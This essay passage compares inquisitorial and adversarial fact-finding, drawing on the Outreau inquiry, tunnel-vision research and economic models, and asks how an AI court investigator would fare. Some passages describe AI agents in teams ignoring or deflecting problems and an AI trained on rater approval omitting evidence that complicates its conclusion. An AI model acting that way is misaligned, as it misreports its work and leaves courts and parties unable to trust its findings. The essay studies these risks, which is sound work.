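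The storm may be easier to use. Bernstein notes an exception for facts of public record, and section 291 of the *German Code of Civil Procedure*, as published by Gesetze im Internet, is headed "Common knowledge". Official rainfall figures might qualify, though they would not prove that this cellar flooded. The exception could become much larger if courts applied it to everything public that an AI can look up in seconds. It might then cover permit files, old news reports and satellite images, and the production principle would protect little except private records.

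### Can a judge ignore what the AI has found?

All of this assumes that a judge can read about the flood and then decide the case as if they hadn't. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested this in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005) by giving American judges hypothetical cases with and without information that the law told them to disregard. The judges often failed to disregard it, for example when it came from a privileged conversation with a lawyer or concerned a plaintiff's criminal record. They were better at disregarding some other kinds, such as a confession obtained in breach of the right to a lawyer. German judges might do better or worse, but it would be unwise to assume they would do much better.

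An American judge can keep forbidden evidence from a jury, but in a German civil court the judge who rules that a fact may not be considered also decides the case. A judge who knows about the flood might question the owner harder about the old stains, or find the builder's witnesses slightly more believable. The written judgment would mention only permitted evidence, so an appeal court could not detect the influence.

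The simplest remedy is for the court to limit the search with an order, like the one for a witness, that lists the disputed facts and the records the AI may consult. In the cellar case, the AI might look for the amount of sealing compound in the delivery notes and the slope of the drain in the contractor's messages, without opening any bank statements. A log of its searches would let the parties check that it kept to the order. Limiting the search protects autonomy, privacy and impartiality, but it gives up much of the benefit of an investigator. The AI would miss the flood unless the builder had already raised the earlier state of the walls.

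Alternatively, the AI could search widely while a clerk or a second system screened its findings before the judge saw them. The judge would not learn of the flood, but the AI would still have gone through the owner's bank records. The screener would also have to decide what was relevant, out of the parties' sight. And if the owner won, the court would find it very hard to explain the damages to the builder, because its own files would hold evidence that the award was too high.

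The court could also disclose everything to both sides and let them decide what to plead. This option comes closest to the truth and would answer much of Huang's complaint about unequal information. It also leaves the parties some control, since the owner could still choose not to sue over the wiring. But the builder would get to read the owner's bank records, and a case about damp could grow to cover everything wrong with the house. Some people with good claims would probably not sue if the court would search their private affairs and show their opponent what it found.

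In ordinary civil cases, it is probably best to limit the AI's search to the pleaded disputes and send the results to both parties before the judge sees them. The court would sometimes miss facts outside those disputes, such as a flood, but German civil courts already accept that risk. An AI investigator with wider powers would fit better in custody, tax or benefits cases, where the court has to look for the facts anyway. Even there, the duty to find the facts would not by itself justify searching every record the AI could reach.

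## How does a single investigator go wrong?

German civil judges mostly work with what the parties bring them. The French investigating judge, or *juge d'instruction*, decides what evidence to look for, and so is a closer counterpart to an AI investigator. In serious criminal cases, a prosecutor asks the judge to investigate a set of alleged facts. The judge questions suspects and witnesses, directs the police, appoints experts, and then either drops the case or sends it to other judges for trial. Article 81 of the French code of criminal procedure requires the judge to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt.

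An investigating judge has to build up a suspicion and try to disprove it at the same time, which is harder than it sounds. In a case from Outreau, a town in northern France, the judge did far too little to disprove the suspicion. The case ended so badly that the French president apologised and parliament opened an inquiry. The Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (2006) is unusually detailed because the deputies had the whole case file and heard 221 people, including the judge.

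### What happened at Outreau

In December 2000, social workers reported that four young brothers had described sexual abuse by their parents. The parents went to prison in February 2001 to await trial, and the mother confessed. The abuse was real, and a court eventually convicted both parents and another couple who had also confessed.

But the boys had named other adults too, and the mother confirmed name after name. The first suspects were neighbours, followed by a taxi driver, then a bailiff and his wife. The judge and the prosecutor came to believe that a ring was selling films of the abuse and taking children to Belgium. A police commissioner told the deputies he had soon realised that, if they kept listening to the mother, half of Outreau would be accused and the other half would be victims.

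A court in Saint-Omer tried seventeen people in 2004, acquitting seven and convicting ten. Six of the ten appealed, and a court in Paris acquitted all six on 1 December 2005. Twelve of the thirteen people acquitted had together spent almost 26 years in detention. Another suspect had died in prison before the trial.

The investigating judge, Fabrice Burgaud, was in his first post and had finished his training only months before the case began.

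### Questions that supplied the answers

The police found pornographic videos at the parents' home, but no films of the abuse and no trace of a trade in them. The case against the other suspects therefore depended almost entirely on what people said.

French judges can test an accusation by bringing the suspect and the accuser face to face. Burgaud held 17 of these meetings, 14 of them with the accusers in a group. He would remind the mother of her earlier statement and ask her to confirm it. The man and woman from the other couple would agree, usually in vaguer terms. He would then ask the suspect how three people held in separate prisons could tell the same story. But they had just heard each other tell it, and some had also been able to read the file. Defence lawyers repeatedly asked for separate meetings, and Burgaud refused.

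Burgaud also repeated questions until the answer changed. In October 2001 he asked the man from the other couple about the bailiff, and the man said he did not know anyone of that name. Burgaud asked whether he was afraid of the bailiff, then whether the bailiff had threatened him, and the man again replied that he did not know him. A little later Burgaud asked whether he was quite certain that the bailiff had not raped the children, and the man then accused the bailiff.

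In the same interview, Burgaud told him that the investigation had shown that 16 other adults were involved, and asked him about each. The man confirmed that many of them were. The deputies found no evidence in the file for Burgaud's claim, and none of the 16 had been charged.

In June 2001 the mother wrote to Burgaud that the more she told the truth, the more he tried to get her to lie.

### Evidence that did not fit

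The file contained plenty of evidence in favour of the suspects. The Assemblée nationale's deputies describe several examples.

| Suspect | Evidence in the suspect's favour | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| A baker | The four boys disagreed about what she had done and to whom. One said she had six children, but she had one. | Burgaud asked her how four children could make similar statements. She went to prison. |
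| The taxi driver | He spent the only date anyone gave for his crimes at a golf competition. | His lawyer had to ask for the alibi to be checked. The police confirmed it, but he still went to trial. |
| The supposed ringleader | A large cyst disfigured his face until October 1998. None of the three adult accusers remembered it. | Burgaud asked the mother whether the abuse in 1998 had taken place after the operation. She said yes. |
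| The bailiff's wife | A doctor who examined one boy soon after she had allegedly abused him found no clinical sign of it. | A second judge refused to put the doctor's report in the file. The appeal judges overruled him, but still sent her to trial. |

The best evidence came from a letter that a young man in custody, who was later acquitted, wrote to Burgaud in January 2002. He falsely claimed that he had seen the boys' father murder a Belgian girl, partly to show that the mother would confirm anything. Burgaud read her the letter and asked whether it was true. She confirmed it and described the girl's tracksuit and shoes. The police dug for a body and found nothing, and Belgium had no record of a missing girl. In February the young man told Burgaud why he had invented the story.

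This was close to a controlled test of the main witness's reliability, and she failed it. But Burgaud did not re-examine her other accusations. In April he separated the murder from the rest of the case, so the defence lost access to that part of the file. Several defence lawyers believed he and the prosecutor did this to save the case. The deputies suspected he was also in a hurry to finish, because he knew by then that he was moving to a job in Paris.

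### Why nobody stopped it

Burgaud told the deputies that neither the prosecutor nor the appeal judges had ever warned him that he was on the wrong track. This seems to be true, and it is the most worrying part of the affair, because French procedure had several checks on the investigating judge.

The prosecutor shared Burgaud's theory from early on. In June 2001 he told his superiors that the sale of films was an established fact, although the file contained no evidence of it. He never appealed any of Burgaud's decisions during the investigation. A July 2002 police report found no support for an organised ring, and the prosecution chose not to call its author as a witness at the first trial. The chief prosecutor at the appeal court wrote to the justice ministry that this was because the report's conclusions were too cautious and subjective.

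At the end of an investigation, the prosecutor recommends what to do with each suspect, and the investigating judge decides. By then a second judge, Cyril Lacombe, had taken over. A week after receiving the prosecutor's text, he signed a 93-page decision that was almost identical to it. Both documents attributed to one suspect a "desire for nomination", a slip for "domination". Both accused a father of abusing his son between 1998 and May 2000, though the boy was born in August 2000. Lacombe said he had reused the text wherever he agreed with it. The judge who presided over the Paris trial thought investigating judges did the same in 95% of cases.

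The defence could not get a second opinion on the expert reports either. A psychologist had found traits typical of sexual abusers in ten of the suspects, but the psychiatrists had found them in none. Burgaud turned down every request for a new psychological or psychiatric examination, and the appeal judges upheld him each time. He refused one request on the grounds that the expert was competent and had answered the questions clearly, though Burgaud himself had chosen the expert and written the questions. One suspect's lawyer noticed the contradiction only when he received the psychiatrists' report, weeks after the psychologist's. By then the ten days for challenging the psychologist had passed.

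Other judges reviewed the detentions. For seven of the suspects, the appeal judges confirmed 60 of 67 decisions. Their presiding judge said they held three hearings a week, with about 25 cases at each. One of his colleagues asked the deputies why she should go further if she had read another judge's reasons and agreed with them. The judges who ruled first on requests for release had no legal power to summon the prisoner, and one of them first saw the accused on television, during the trial. One defence lawyer counted sixty judges and prosecutors who saw the file without raising the alarm.

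A few people expressed doubts. A detention judge who had once been an investigating judge told Burgaud that he disagreed with the group meetings, but he had no authority over how Burgaud ran the investigation, and nothing changed.

### The open trial and the reforms

The case collapsed at Saint-Omer, when two of the people who had confessed withdrew their accusations against others in open court. The accused could finally confront the children who had named them. The court also removed the psychologist who had vouched for the children, after lawyers revealed that she chaired an association funded by one of the parties. One of the lawyers complained that the defence had asked for all these tests of the evidence during the investigation and been refused.

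Open argument did not work right away. The first court heard the retractions and still convicted six innocent people. Only a second trial, at which the police commissioner did testify, cleared them.

In March 2007, parliament passed a reform that gave suspects the right to ask for a separate meeting with each accuser and required judges to record interviews with suspects in the most serious cases. A decision to send someone to trial had to set out the evidence on both sides. The most ambitious change would have replaced the lone investigating judge with a panel of three from 2010. France did not have enough judges, so successive governments postponed the change, and parliament abandoned it in 2016. Larger courts did get groups of investigating judges, and two or more can share a difficult case.

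I would not assume that panels would have prevented Outreau, since the appeal judges who kept confirming Burgaud's decisions already sat in threes.

### How tunnel vision works

Few people involved in the case seem to have acted in bad faith. Maegherman (2023), in *Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt*, explains how people can go wrong even in good faith. Tunnel vision, the danger that Fuller saw in active judges, means seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that confirm a first hypothesis. That hypothesis may come from almost anything, such as an incriminating file. Once people believe it, evidence against it causes discomfort, which they relieve by playing down the evidence or finding more support for their belief.

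At Outreau, the investigator's first belief was correct, which probably made things worse. Because the boys and their mother had told the truth about the parents, it was natural to trust what they said about everyone else.

Experiments support this account. In a study by the German criminal lawyer Bernd Schünemann, two groups of judges read the same trial proceedings, but one group had first received more incriminating information. In that group 82% would have convicted, compared with 53% in the other. In another study, prosecutors leaned towards guilt only after they had decided to charge a suspect. This is a good reason not to let an investigator announce a conclusion early.

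Professional training helps a little. Psychologists often use a puzzle that can be solved only by looking for the case that would break a rule. Usually fewer than 10% of people solve it, compared with 32% and 22% of Dutch judges in two studies. People are also bad at noticing their own bias. In one survey, most forensic examiners agreed that bias was a problem in forensic science, but only a small minority thought it might affect them.

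### What reduces it

Making an investigator consider an alternative scenario, for example that somebody else committed the crime, does not seem to be enough on its own to correct bias. In an experiment by O'Brien, which Maegherman describes, people read a mock police file, and those asked to name a suspect partway through became more biased. Thinking of other possible culprits did not remove the bias, but listing reasons why their own suspect might be innocent did. In an experiment by Rassin, people who only read an alternative scenario remained biased, while those who worked through the evidence with a pen-and-paper tool were less biased.

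This fits the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsification. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, so it is more useful to look for a black one. At Outreau, that would have meant checking the taxi driver's alibi before charging him. Dutch judges told Maegherman that they did consider alternatives, but they described trying to confirm the prosecution's scenario and refute the defence's, which is still tunnel vision.

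More formal methods have had mixed results. Intelligence analysts use the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. They then prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This exposes evidence that looks damning but fits every explanation equally well. When Maegherman and colleagues tested the method, participants did not seem to follow the steps despite explicit instructions.

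Another option is to require investigators to give reasons, as judges already do. In a further experiment, Maegherman and colleagues asked people to explain a verdict under either Dutch rules or German rules, which demand more discussion of evidence against the verdict. People following the German rules wrote more about the evidence for innocence but convicted just as often. A balanced explanation is therefore weak evidence of a balanced investigation, and this matters for AI systems because they can easily write balanced explanations.

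### Would two sides have done better?

*Truth-finding, procedural traditions and cultural trust* (Brants and Field, 2016) makes the best case for not blaming inquisitorial procedure alone. It argues that each legal tradition is most vulnerable where its lawyers place the most trust. Dutch courts trust that an impartial official has investigated thoroughly and put the evidence for both sides in the file. English courts trust that the defence can investigate for itself and expose weaknesses by cross-examination. When these assumptions are false, people in the system are slow to notice because their everyday work relies on them.

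Both countries have convicted innocent people in this way. In the Schiedam Park murder, a Dutch court convicted a man who had confessed to killing a ten-year-old girl in 2000. Another man later confessed, and his DNA matched traces from the crime. Forensic scientists had doubted the first man's guilt, but the trial judges never heard about their doubts. In England, Judith Ward spent 18 years in prison for a 1974 coach bombing. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 1992, largely because the prosecution and its scientists had withheld evidence from her lawyers, who therefore couldn't use it to challenge the case against her.

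Brants and Field also compare both systems with scientific research, in which people form a theory, collect data to test it, revise the theory and collect more data. An inquisitorial judge can do this by ordering new investigations. In a classic adversarial case, nobody neutral can do it, because the court hears the evidence only after the investigation is over. But scientists also have rivals eager to prove them wrong, and a lone investigator has none. The legal scholar Boštjan Zupančič, whom they cite, adds that sticking with one hypothesis takes less work than changing it. He thinks only a strong bias the other way can counteract a suspicion of guilt.

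The defence lawyers at Outreau had that bias. They found the cyst, the golf competition and the missing medical report, but they had no power to make anyone act on this evidence.

### Would an AI investigator share the fault?

An AI investigator would avoid some of the problems in the Outreau investigation. It would not be waiting for a transfer to Paris, and it could read all 6,800 documents in the file before every decision. It would easily notice that a man was accused of abusing a child before the child was born.

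Lawyers pointed out many of the contradictions in the Outreau case at the time, and Burgaud explained them away, so oversight explains less of the case than one might expect. The important question is therefore how an AI treats evidence against a theory it has already adopted.

AI agents work in steps, each building on a record of the earlier ones. Suppose the investigator in the damp cellar case reads the delivery notes first and records that the seal is probably too thin. It then reads the drainage contractor's messages with that note already in its record. It might ask the neighbour when the damp came through the wall, which assumes the answer, instead of asking where the water came from.

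Language models have shown a similar weakness in simpler tasks. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same problems either all at once or a piece at a time. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces, partly because the models guessed at an answer early and then relied on it too much. The tasks included writing code and solving maths problems, and models have improved a great deal since. But information also arrives in pieces during an investigation, so I would want current systems tested on realistic case files before a court relied on one.

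Adding more agents may not solve the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) studied software and consulting tasks and found that agents in teams checked less than agents working alone and more often ignored or deflected problems. Diffusion of responsibility caused much of this, and it also fits the sixty people who saw the Outreau file. Having the agents criticise each other did not reliably help, but naming one as safety lead did. For a court, this suggests giving one agent the job of trying to refute the current theory. Even then, agents built on the same model may share its blind spots.

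AI has one large advantage here because it can start again, whereas a judge can't forget a file and read it in a different order. A court could run the same AI investigator on the cellar file twenty times, sometimes starting with the delivery notes and sometimes with the contractor's messages. If its conclusion depended on what it read first, the judge would know not to trust it. A reviewing agent could also work from the original documents without seeing the first agent's conclusions, which the reviewers at Outreau rarely did. Finally, a court could repeat the young man's experiment safely by planting an invented fact in a test file and seeing whether the AI builds on it.

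These checks would be better at catching conclusions that vary between runs than mistakes that every run repeats. If the AI always failed to ask about the drain, all twenty runs would agree. The parties are most likely to notice such an omission, so they need a way to make the investigator look into it. At Outreau, they had to ask the judge whose theory they were attacking. With an AI investigator, extra inquiries would usually be inexpensive, so a court could let each side order a certain number without anyone's approval. A judge who played no part in the investigation could rule on any further requests.

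## What do experiments and economic models say about one neutral inquirer against two advocates?

Nobody knows how often real courts get the facts wrong, so psychologists and economists have studied small artificial disputes in which they control what evidence exists. The psychologists have students play lawyers and judges, while the economists work out what self-interested, rational parties would do. Both groups had humans in mind, who work for pay and whose time is expensive. An AI can search cheaply and earns nothing, so only some of their results apply to AI.

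### Who searches harder?

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested whether having a client makes a lawyer gather more evidence. Their subjects were 104 first-year law students. In the test case, a man knocked down in a tavern by his friend stabbed the friend with a piece of glass, and the only issue was whether he acted in self-defence. The students bought facts from the experimenters, at a price that rose with each purchase, and then chose which ones to give the judge. Half of them stood to earn more if their client won. The other half were told to help the judge, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The experimenters also set the share of purchased facts that favoured the student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

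Having a client made students search harder only when the facts were unfavorable. Advocates who faced another advocate bought 27.5 facts on average when a quarter of the facts helped them, but only 17.0 when three-quarters did. Neutral students bought between 19 and 24 regardless of what they found. The judge received about the same number of different facts in every arrangement.

The mix was different, though. Two neutral students passed on roughly the balance of evidence they had found. When that balance was 25 to 75, two advocates gave the judge about 36 to 64, because the advocate with the weak case bought more facts, 27.5 against the opponent's 17. By a rough calculation, about 7 of the 27.5 and 13 of the 17 favoured the side that bought them. Each advocate kept back nearly everything unfavourable, so the weaker side supplied about 7 of the 20 facts the judge heard.

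Lind and colleagues thought the losing side's extra effort could protect a party from bad luck, because it helps correct a misleading impression when the first evidence to turn up is unrepresentative. But when that evidence is representative, the extra effort makes a bad case look better than it is. The experiment does not show which happens more often.

In *Book Review*, their 1977 review of the book in which Thibaut and Walker collected these studies, Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers would behave like the students. A lawyer with a full caseload may respond to bad early evidence by seeking a settlement and working on a more promising case.

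An AI advocate would not have to ration its time like this. If searching takes almost no effort, two AI advocates would between them present every fact in the pile, in its original 25 to 75 balance. A neutral AI could read the whole pile too, so the argument that advocates dig harder is much weaker when the evidence is a fixed set of records. It is stronger when somebody has to think of a new place to look. Lind and colleagues expected neutral investigators to stop once they felt sure of the answer, and an AI could still settle on an answer too early even if searching were easy.

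### Does a second speaker help a biased judge?

In an earlier experiment, published in 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind studied judges who expect a defendant to be guilty. They wrote fifty short statements about a tavern fight, half suggesting lawful self-defence and half suggesting the opposite. They first biased half of their student judges by reading them similar cases in which the conduct was mostly unlawful. Then either one person read out all fifty statements, or two people at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense" read out twenty-five each.

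The number of speakers made no significant difference to unbiased judges, but biased judges convicted more often when one person read everything. All the judges heard the same facts, so the second speaker must have changed how they listened. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what advocates say because they expect a slant, and are less critical of someone who seems balanced. If so, a judge might examine a neutral AI's report less carefully than the same facts from two AI advocates. Easier search would not fix this, so the argument for advocates still holds.

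The experiment is much weaker evidence about who should gather the facts. Damaška objected that the judges sat silently in both versions, so neither was really inquisitorial. The judges also took every statement as true, so the exercise was more like hearing closing arguments than evidence. And since the case had no right answer, the biased judges may have been correct. For AI, the practical lesson is about presentation. A court could have one neutral system gather the evidence and two others present it from opposite sides, so that it still hears a second speaker but doesn't rely on advocates to find the evidence.

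### Finding a fact that one side is hiding

*Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on hidden facts that Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek published in 2000. One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and knew something that would discredit his case. In the adversarial version, the two parties developed and presented all the facts, and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result.

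The inquisitorial referee revealed more information and decided more accurately when only "Mr. Wrong" knew the damaging fact, but the adversarial procedure did better on both measures when "Mr. Right" had a clue to what it was.

The owner of the damp cellar, for example, might be hiding the drainage contractor's warning about the shallow pipe. If the builder doesn't know the warning exists, his advocate may not know what to ask for, and an investigator who goes through everything has a better chance of finding it. If the contractor's apprentice once mentioned the warning to the builder, his advocate can ask about it directly. An AI investigator with access to all the owner's messages might find the warning either way. But if the contractor gave it in person, the only trace may be the builder's memory of what the apprentice said. An investigator should therefore ask both parties what they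 suspect before it starts. The experiment tested the two procedures separately, so it cannot show how well that combination would work.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts also studied, in 1986, when parties would reveal such facts without a clever question. They assumed that parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose the builder knows the thickness of the seal, somewhere between 1 and 5 millimetres, and can prove it. A builder with a 5-millimetre seal will prove it. The judge knows this and takes silence to mean 4 millimetres or less. A builder with 4 millimetres would then rather prove it than look worse, so the judge takes silence to mean 3 or less, and so on down to 1. A sceptical judge can therefore learn the exact thickness from a single interested party.

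A judge who does not reason this way may still get the right answer if both parties know the thickness and want opposite results, because any mistake would hurt one of them, and that party would produce the proof. This is one of the best theoretical arguments for having two sides, but it fails if evidence is easy to fake. Emons and Fluet, in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, let the parties misrepresent evidence at a cost, and found that either procedure can be better depending on the conditions. AI makes it very easy to produce a convincing false invoice, which is a reason to have somebody collect the originals from the supplier.

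The reasoning from silence also fails if the builder may never have measured the seal. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two self-interested parties. In his model, hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator would on average be as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses if nobody proves anything.

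As a simplified example, suppose the owner and the builder are equally likely to be in the right. The owner has a 90% chance of holding proof of what happened, and the builder has a 30% chance. An arbitrator working alone has the average of these chances, 60%, of finding proof and guesses in the other 40% of cases, so is right 80% of the time. If the parties argue instead, and the owner loses unless they prove their case, a builder who is in the right always wins, and an owner who is in the right wins 90% of the time. The decision is then right in 95% of cases, because the owner is so likely to have proof that failing to produce it is good evidence for the builder.

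A neutral AI that could open both parties' files would do slightly better. Assuming each party's chance of having proof is independent of the other's, the AI would lack proof only when both parties lacked it, in 7% of cases. Guessing in those cases would make it right 96.5% of the time overall. Shin's argument is therefore strong against an inquirer with poorer access than the parties, but weak if the court can make both parties open their files. German civil courts generally cannot do this, so the argument still holds there. It also holds for anything people know but never wrote down.

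Human judges may not be very good at drawing conclusions from a party's silence. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at cases from the same experiment in which the decisive fact never came out. Shin's theory implied that adversarial referees would be more accurate in these cases, but inquisitorial referees were more accurate. Adversarial referees were also more likely to split the money equally, which is natural after hearing two plausible stories but wrong if one party deserves all of it.

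### Paying somebody to look both ways

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, found a different problem with a single investigator, caused by how the investigator is paid. Suppose the investigator searches the cellar for evidence against the seal and evidence against the drain. If the investigator finds evidence against only one, the court blames that part. If the investigator finds both kinds of evidence or neither, the court splits the loss. The court cannot easily check how hard the investigator looked or how good the evidence is, so it ties the pay to the decision.

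Suppose each search costs the investigator 100 euros in time and effort and has a 50% chance of success. The court promises a bonus if the evidence persuades it not to split the loss. An investigator who searches only for evidence against the seal has a 50% chance of the bonus. Searching for evidence against the drain as well leaves that chance at 50%, because the investigator then earns the bonus only if exactly one search succeeds. No bonus is therefore large enough to make the second search worth another 100 euros. An investigator who has already found evidence against the seal would lose the bonus by also finding evidence against the drain.

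If each search has only a 30% chance of success, a bonus can get one inquirer to make both searches, but it is expensive. The inquirer earns the bonus 30% of the time with one search and 42% of the time with two. Those 12 extra percentage points cover the cost of the second search only if the bonus is about 833 euros, and the court then pays 350 euros on average. If the court instead hires two advocates and pays each only if their side wins, each wins 21% of the time when both search, and never wins without searching. A bonus of about 476 euros is enough for each, so the court pays 200 euros on average for the same two searches.

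*Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that pay for evidence instead of decisions and finds that partisan agents still cost less than impartial ones.

The difference between 350 and 200 euros hardly matters for AI, because its searches might cost a few cents. But the problem at 50% remains, because an investigator has no reason to spend even one cent on a search that adds nothing to its reward. Whether an AI investigator has this problem depends on what its training rewards. If developers reward it when human raters find its conclusions clear and decisive, they may recreate the bad bonus. An AI that had found the thin seal would then get a lower reward if it also reported the shallow pipe.

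Developers can avoid this problem by writing their own test files, planting facts on both sides, and rewarding the AI for each one it finds. A court cannot do this for a human investigator in a real case. An advocate is easier to train because winning is simple to measure, but rewarding wins also rewards hiding evidence. AI therefore probably weakens the argument from pay the most, as long as an investigator that looks for evidence on both sides in the test files also does so in real cases, where nobody can score it.

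### What the contest costs

The economic argument against two advocates is that they spend too much trying to beat each other. Guerra and colleagues model a trial as a contest in which each side decides how much to spend, and the bigger spender wins. They represent the judge's own investigation as a head start for the party in the right. Suppose the damages are 100. With no head start, the two sides together spend an average of 100, the whole amount in dispute, and the party in the right wins only half the time. With a head start of 50, they spend an average of 50 and the party in the right wins 62.5% of the time.

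When Guerra and colleagues ran this as an experiment, people spent less under the more inquisitorial rule, fewer cases settled, and defendants who had taken care won more often. Potential defendants also took more care, though this effect was not always statistically significant.

Cheaper tools do not reduce spending in this model, because spending depends on how much the parties can win and on the head start. AI as Normal Technology reached a similar conclusion. But the model assumes that the judge's evidence always helps the party in the right. An AI investigator with a consistent error would sometimes give the head start to the wrong party, and the savings on lawyers would not be worth that harm.

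Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare how the two procedures use evidence. Neither procedure is better in all circumstances. In their model, each party submits its most favourable piece of evidence and the court works from the two extremes, while a neutral inquirer takes the average of a sample. Suppose five holes drilled in the cellar wall show a seal of 2.1, 2.8, 3.0, 3.1 and 4.0 millimetres. The owner submits the 2.1 and the builder the 4.0, so a court that takes the midpoint gets 3.05, almost the same as the neutral average of 3.0. If the last drill hits a lump and shows 6.0 instead of 4.0, the midpoint rises to 4.05 but the average rises only to 3.4.

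Using the extremes also works badly if one side searches more than the other. A builder who can afford fifty holes will probably find a thicker spot than the owner's three holes would suggest. Similarly, an AI advocate can search thousands of documents for a helpful sentence. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. They still think the inquisitorial rule may be better, because private wealth limits what each party can spend. Cheap AI search would help the poorer party. Equal access to AI advocates would help more, since Suttle and Lillis found that a better advocate can also sway the judge.

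*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, by Fluet and Lanzi, models a cross-examiner who tries to persuade the court that the opponent has withheld something relevant. Without safeguards, this makes the court's decisions worse in the model. But Guerra and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins in which competition between two experts led both to tell the truth and improved the decisions. The benefit of competition seems to depend heavily on its rules.

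### Which procedure feels fairer?

Thibaut and Walker's best-known work is about what people want from a procedure. They distinguished decision control (power over the outcome) from process control (power over the evidence that decides it). Inquisitorial and adversarial procedures differ mainly in who has process control. They argued in 1978 that a neutral inquirer suits scientific questions, where the aim is to find the truth, and that advocates suit lawsuits, where the aim is to divide something fairly.

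Thibaut and Walker's experiments supported the second half of this. Participants and observers in simulated trials for business espionage both favoured the adversarial version. So did students in the United States, England, France and Germany when offered a choice of procedures. Participants were more satisfied when there were two lawyers instead of one, when they had a lawyer on their own side, and when they chose that lawyer themselves. Each of these raised satisfaction by about the same amount. Making the judge more active had no effect on how just the procedure seemed, which suggests that people can accept a judge who asks questions if they also have a lawyer of their own.

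Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, cites a 2020 study in which Americans preferred the adversarial system and Dutch participants preferred the inquisitorial one. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, therefore goes too far in writing that experimental subjects invariably prefer adversarial procedure, whatever they are used to at home. Diamond and Zeisel write that college students may want more control than other people do, and that the inquisitorial procedure in some of the experiments was a parody that left out most of what European lawyers do.

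Sevier ran three experiments. People thought inquisitorial procedure put accuracy first and adversarial procedure put fair process first. They thought some cases, such as a murder with an unknown culprit, were mostly about truth rather than fairness. They were more willing to accept a court's decision when the procedure matched the kind of dispute. By this logic, the owner and the builder might accept a neutral finding on where the water came in, but want advocates to argue about whether the builder was careless.

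*From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* applies these ideas to harassment complaints on Discord, where volunteer moderators run many communities. The researchers interviewed five moderators and seven users in 2025 and found that moderators mostly worked like inquisitorial judges. The paper describes users who had to hand over more of a private conversation or risk losing for lack of evidence, and who could not see what the moderators had collected or how they had weighed it. The proposed redesign would let users choose which messages to disclose, while the platform confirms that the messages are real.

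The same freedom would let users leave out messages that make them look bad, and a ban does little to deter somebody who can open a new account. The study bases its designs on twelve interviews and does not measure whether people find adversarial reporting fairer. It is still useful evidence that people dislike an investigation they can't see into, even in a chat group rather than a court.

Cheap search barely weakens the argument that adversarial procedure feels fairer, because people want control over the process for reasons that have little to do with its cost. A neutral AI could give the parties some of that control by showing them its file and accepting their requests, but it could not be on anybody's side. However, these experiments used human lawyers, and a litigant might not get the same comfort from an AI advocate.

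### Opposed AI roles against one AI reader

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents LexGuard, a system for choosing which statutes apply to a criminal case, which comes close to a direct test of opposed AI roles. A prosecutor agent and a defence agent separately read the same account of a case, extract facts and propose statutes. The agents then debate statutes that are easy to confuse, and a logic program checks whether each statute's conditions are met.

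Chen and colleagues removed one component of the system at a time and scored each version on Chinese criminal cases. The score combines the share of the system's chosen statutes that were correct with the share of all correct statutes that it found.

| Version | Score for specific provisions |
|---|---|
| Full system | 78.96 |
| Without the prosecutor and defence roles | 69.60 |
| Without the debate over similar statutes | 67.47 |
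| Without the logic program | 60.97 |
| The language model alone | 69.90 |

Removing the two roles lowered performance by more than nine points, mostly because the system missed more of the correct statutes. This is encouraging for advocates, but it does not isolate the effect of opposition, because removing the roles also removes a second reading of the case. Two neutral readers might have caught the same omissions. The roles also seem to depend on the other parts of the system, since the system without its logic program did worse than the model alone. For general provisions, which apply across many offences, the roles added only about a point and a half. Both agents worked from a finished account of the facts, so the test did not measure how well they find evidence.

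A better test would compare two opposed agents with two neutral ones, using the same model and the same amount of computing, and would make the agents look for the facts. Damaška sketched a suitable experiment for humans in 1975. He proposed filming a staged crime, listing everything a viewer could see, and having people watch the film and then testify. Some judges would question these witnesses themselves, and others would listen while lawyers questioned them. Half of the judges in each group would start out biased. The experimenters would check every finding against the film.

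Researchers could run hundreds of such trials for little money by using AI agents in place of the lawyers and the questioning judge. They could give one side a clue to a hidden fact, as Block and colleagues did, or include a fact that helps neither side, to test whether a neutral investigator searches more widely than two advocates do.

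## How can the parties check an expert chosen by the court?

Thibaut and Walker thought neutral inquiry suited scientific questions best, and German and French courts already use it for such questions. The judge chooses the expert, who reports to the court instead of to a party. Such an expert is the closest human counterpart to a court-appointed AI expert.

Langbein strongly favoured the arrangement. He called the experts whom American parties hire "saxophones", because the lawyer plays the tune. Experts are reluctant to disappoint a client who is paying them. *The Role of Expert Witnesses in German and U.S. Civil Litigation* (Timmerbeil, 2003) gives an example from the lawsuits over silicone breast implants. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that he had examined more than 4,700 women, but a medical student later said that he had paid her $50 an hour to do examinations for him.

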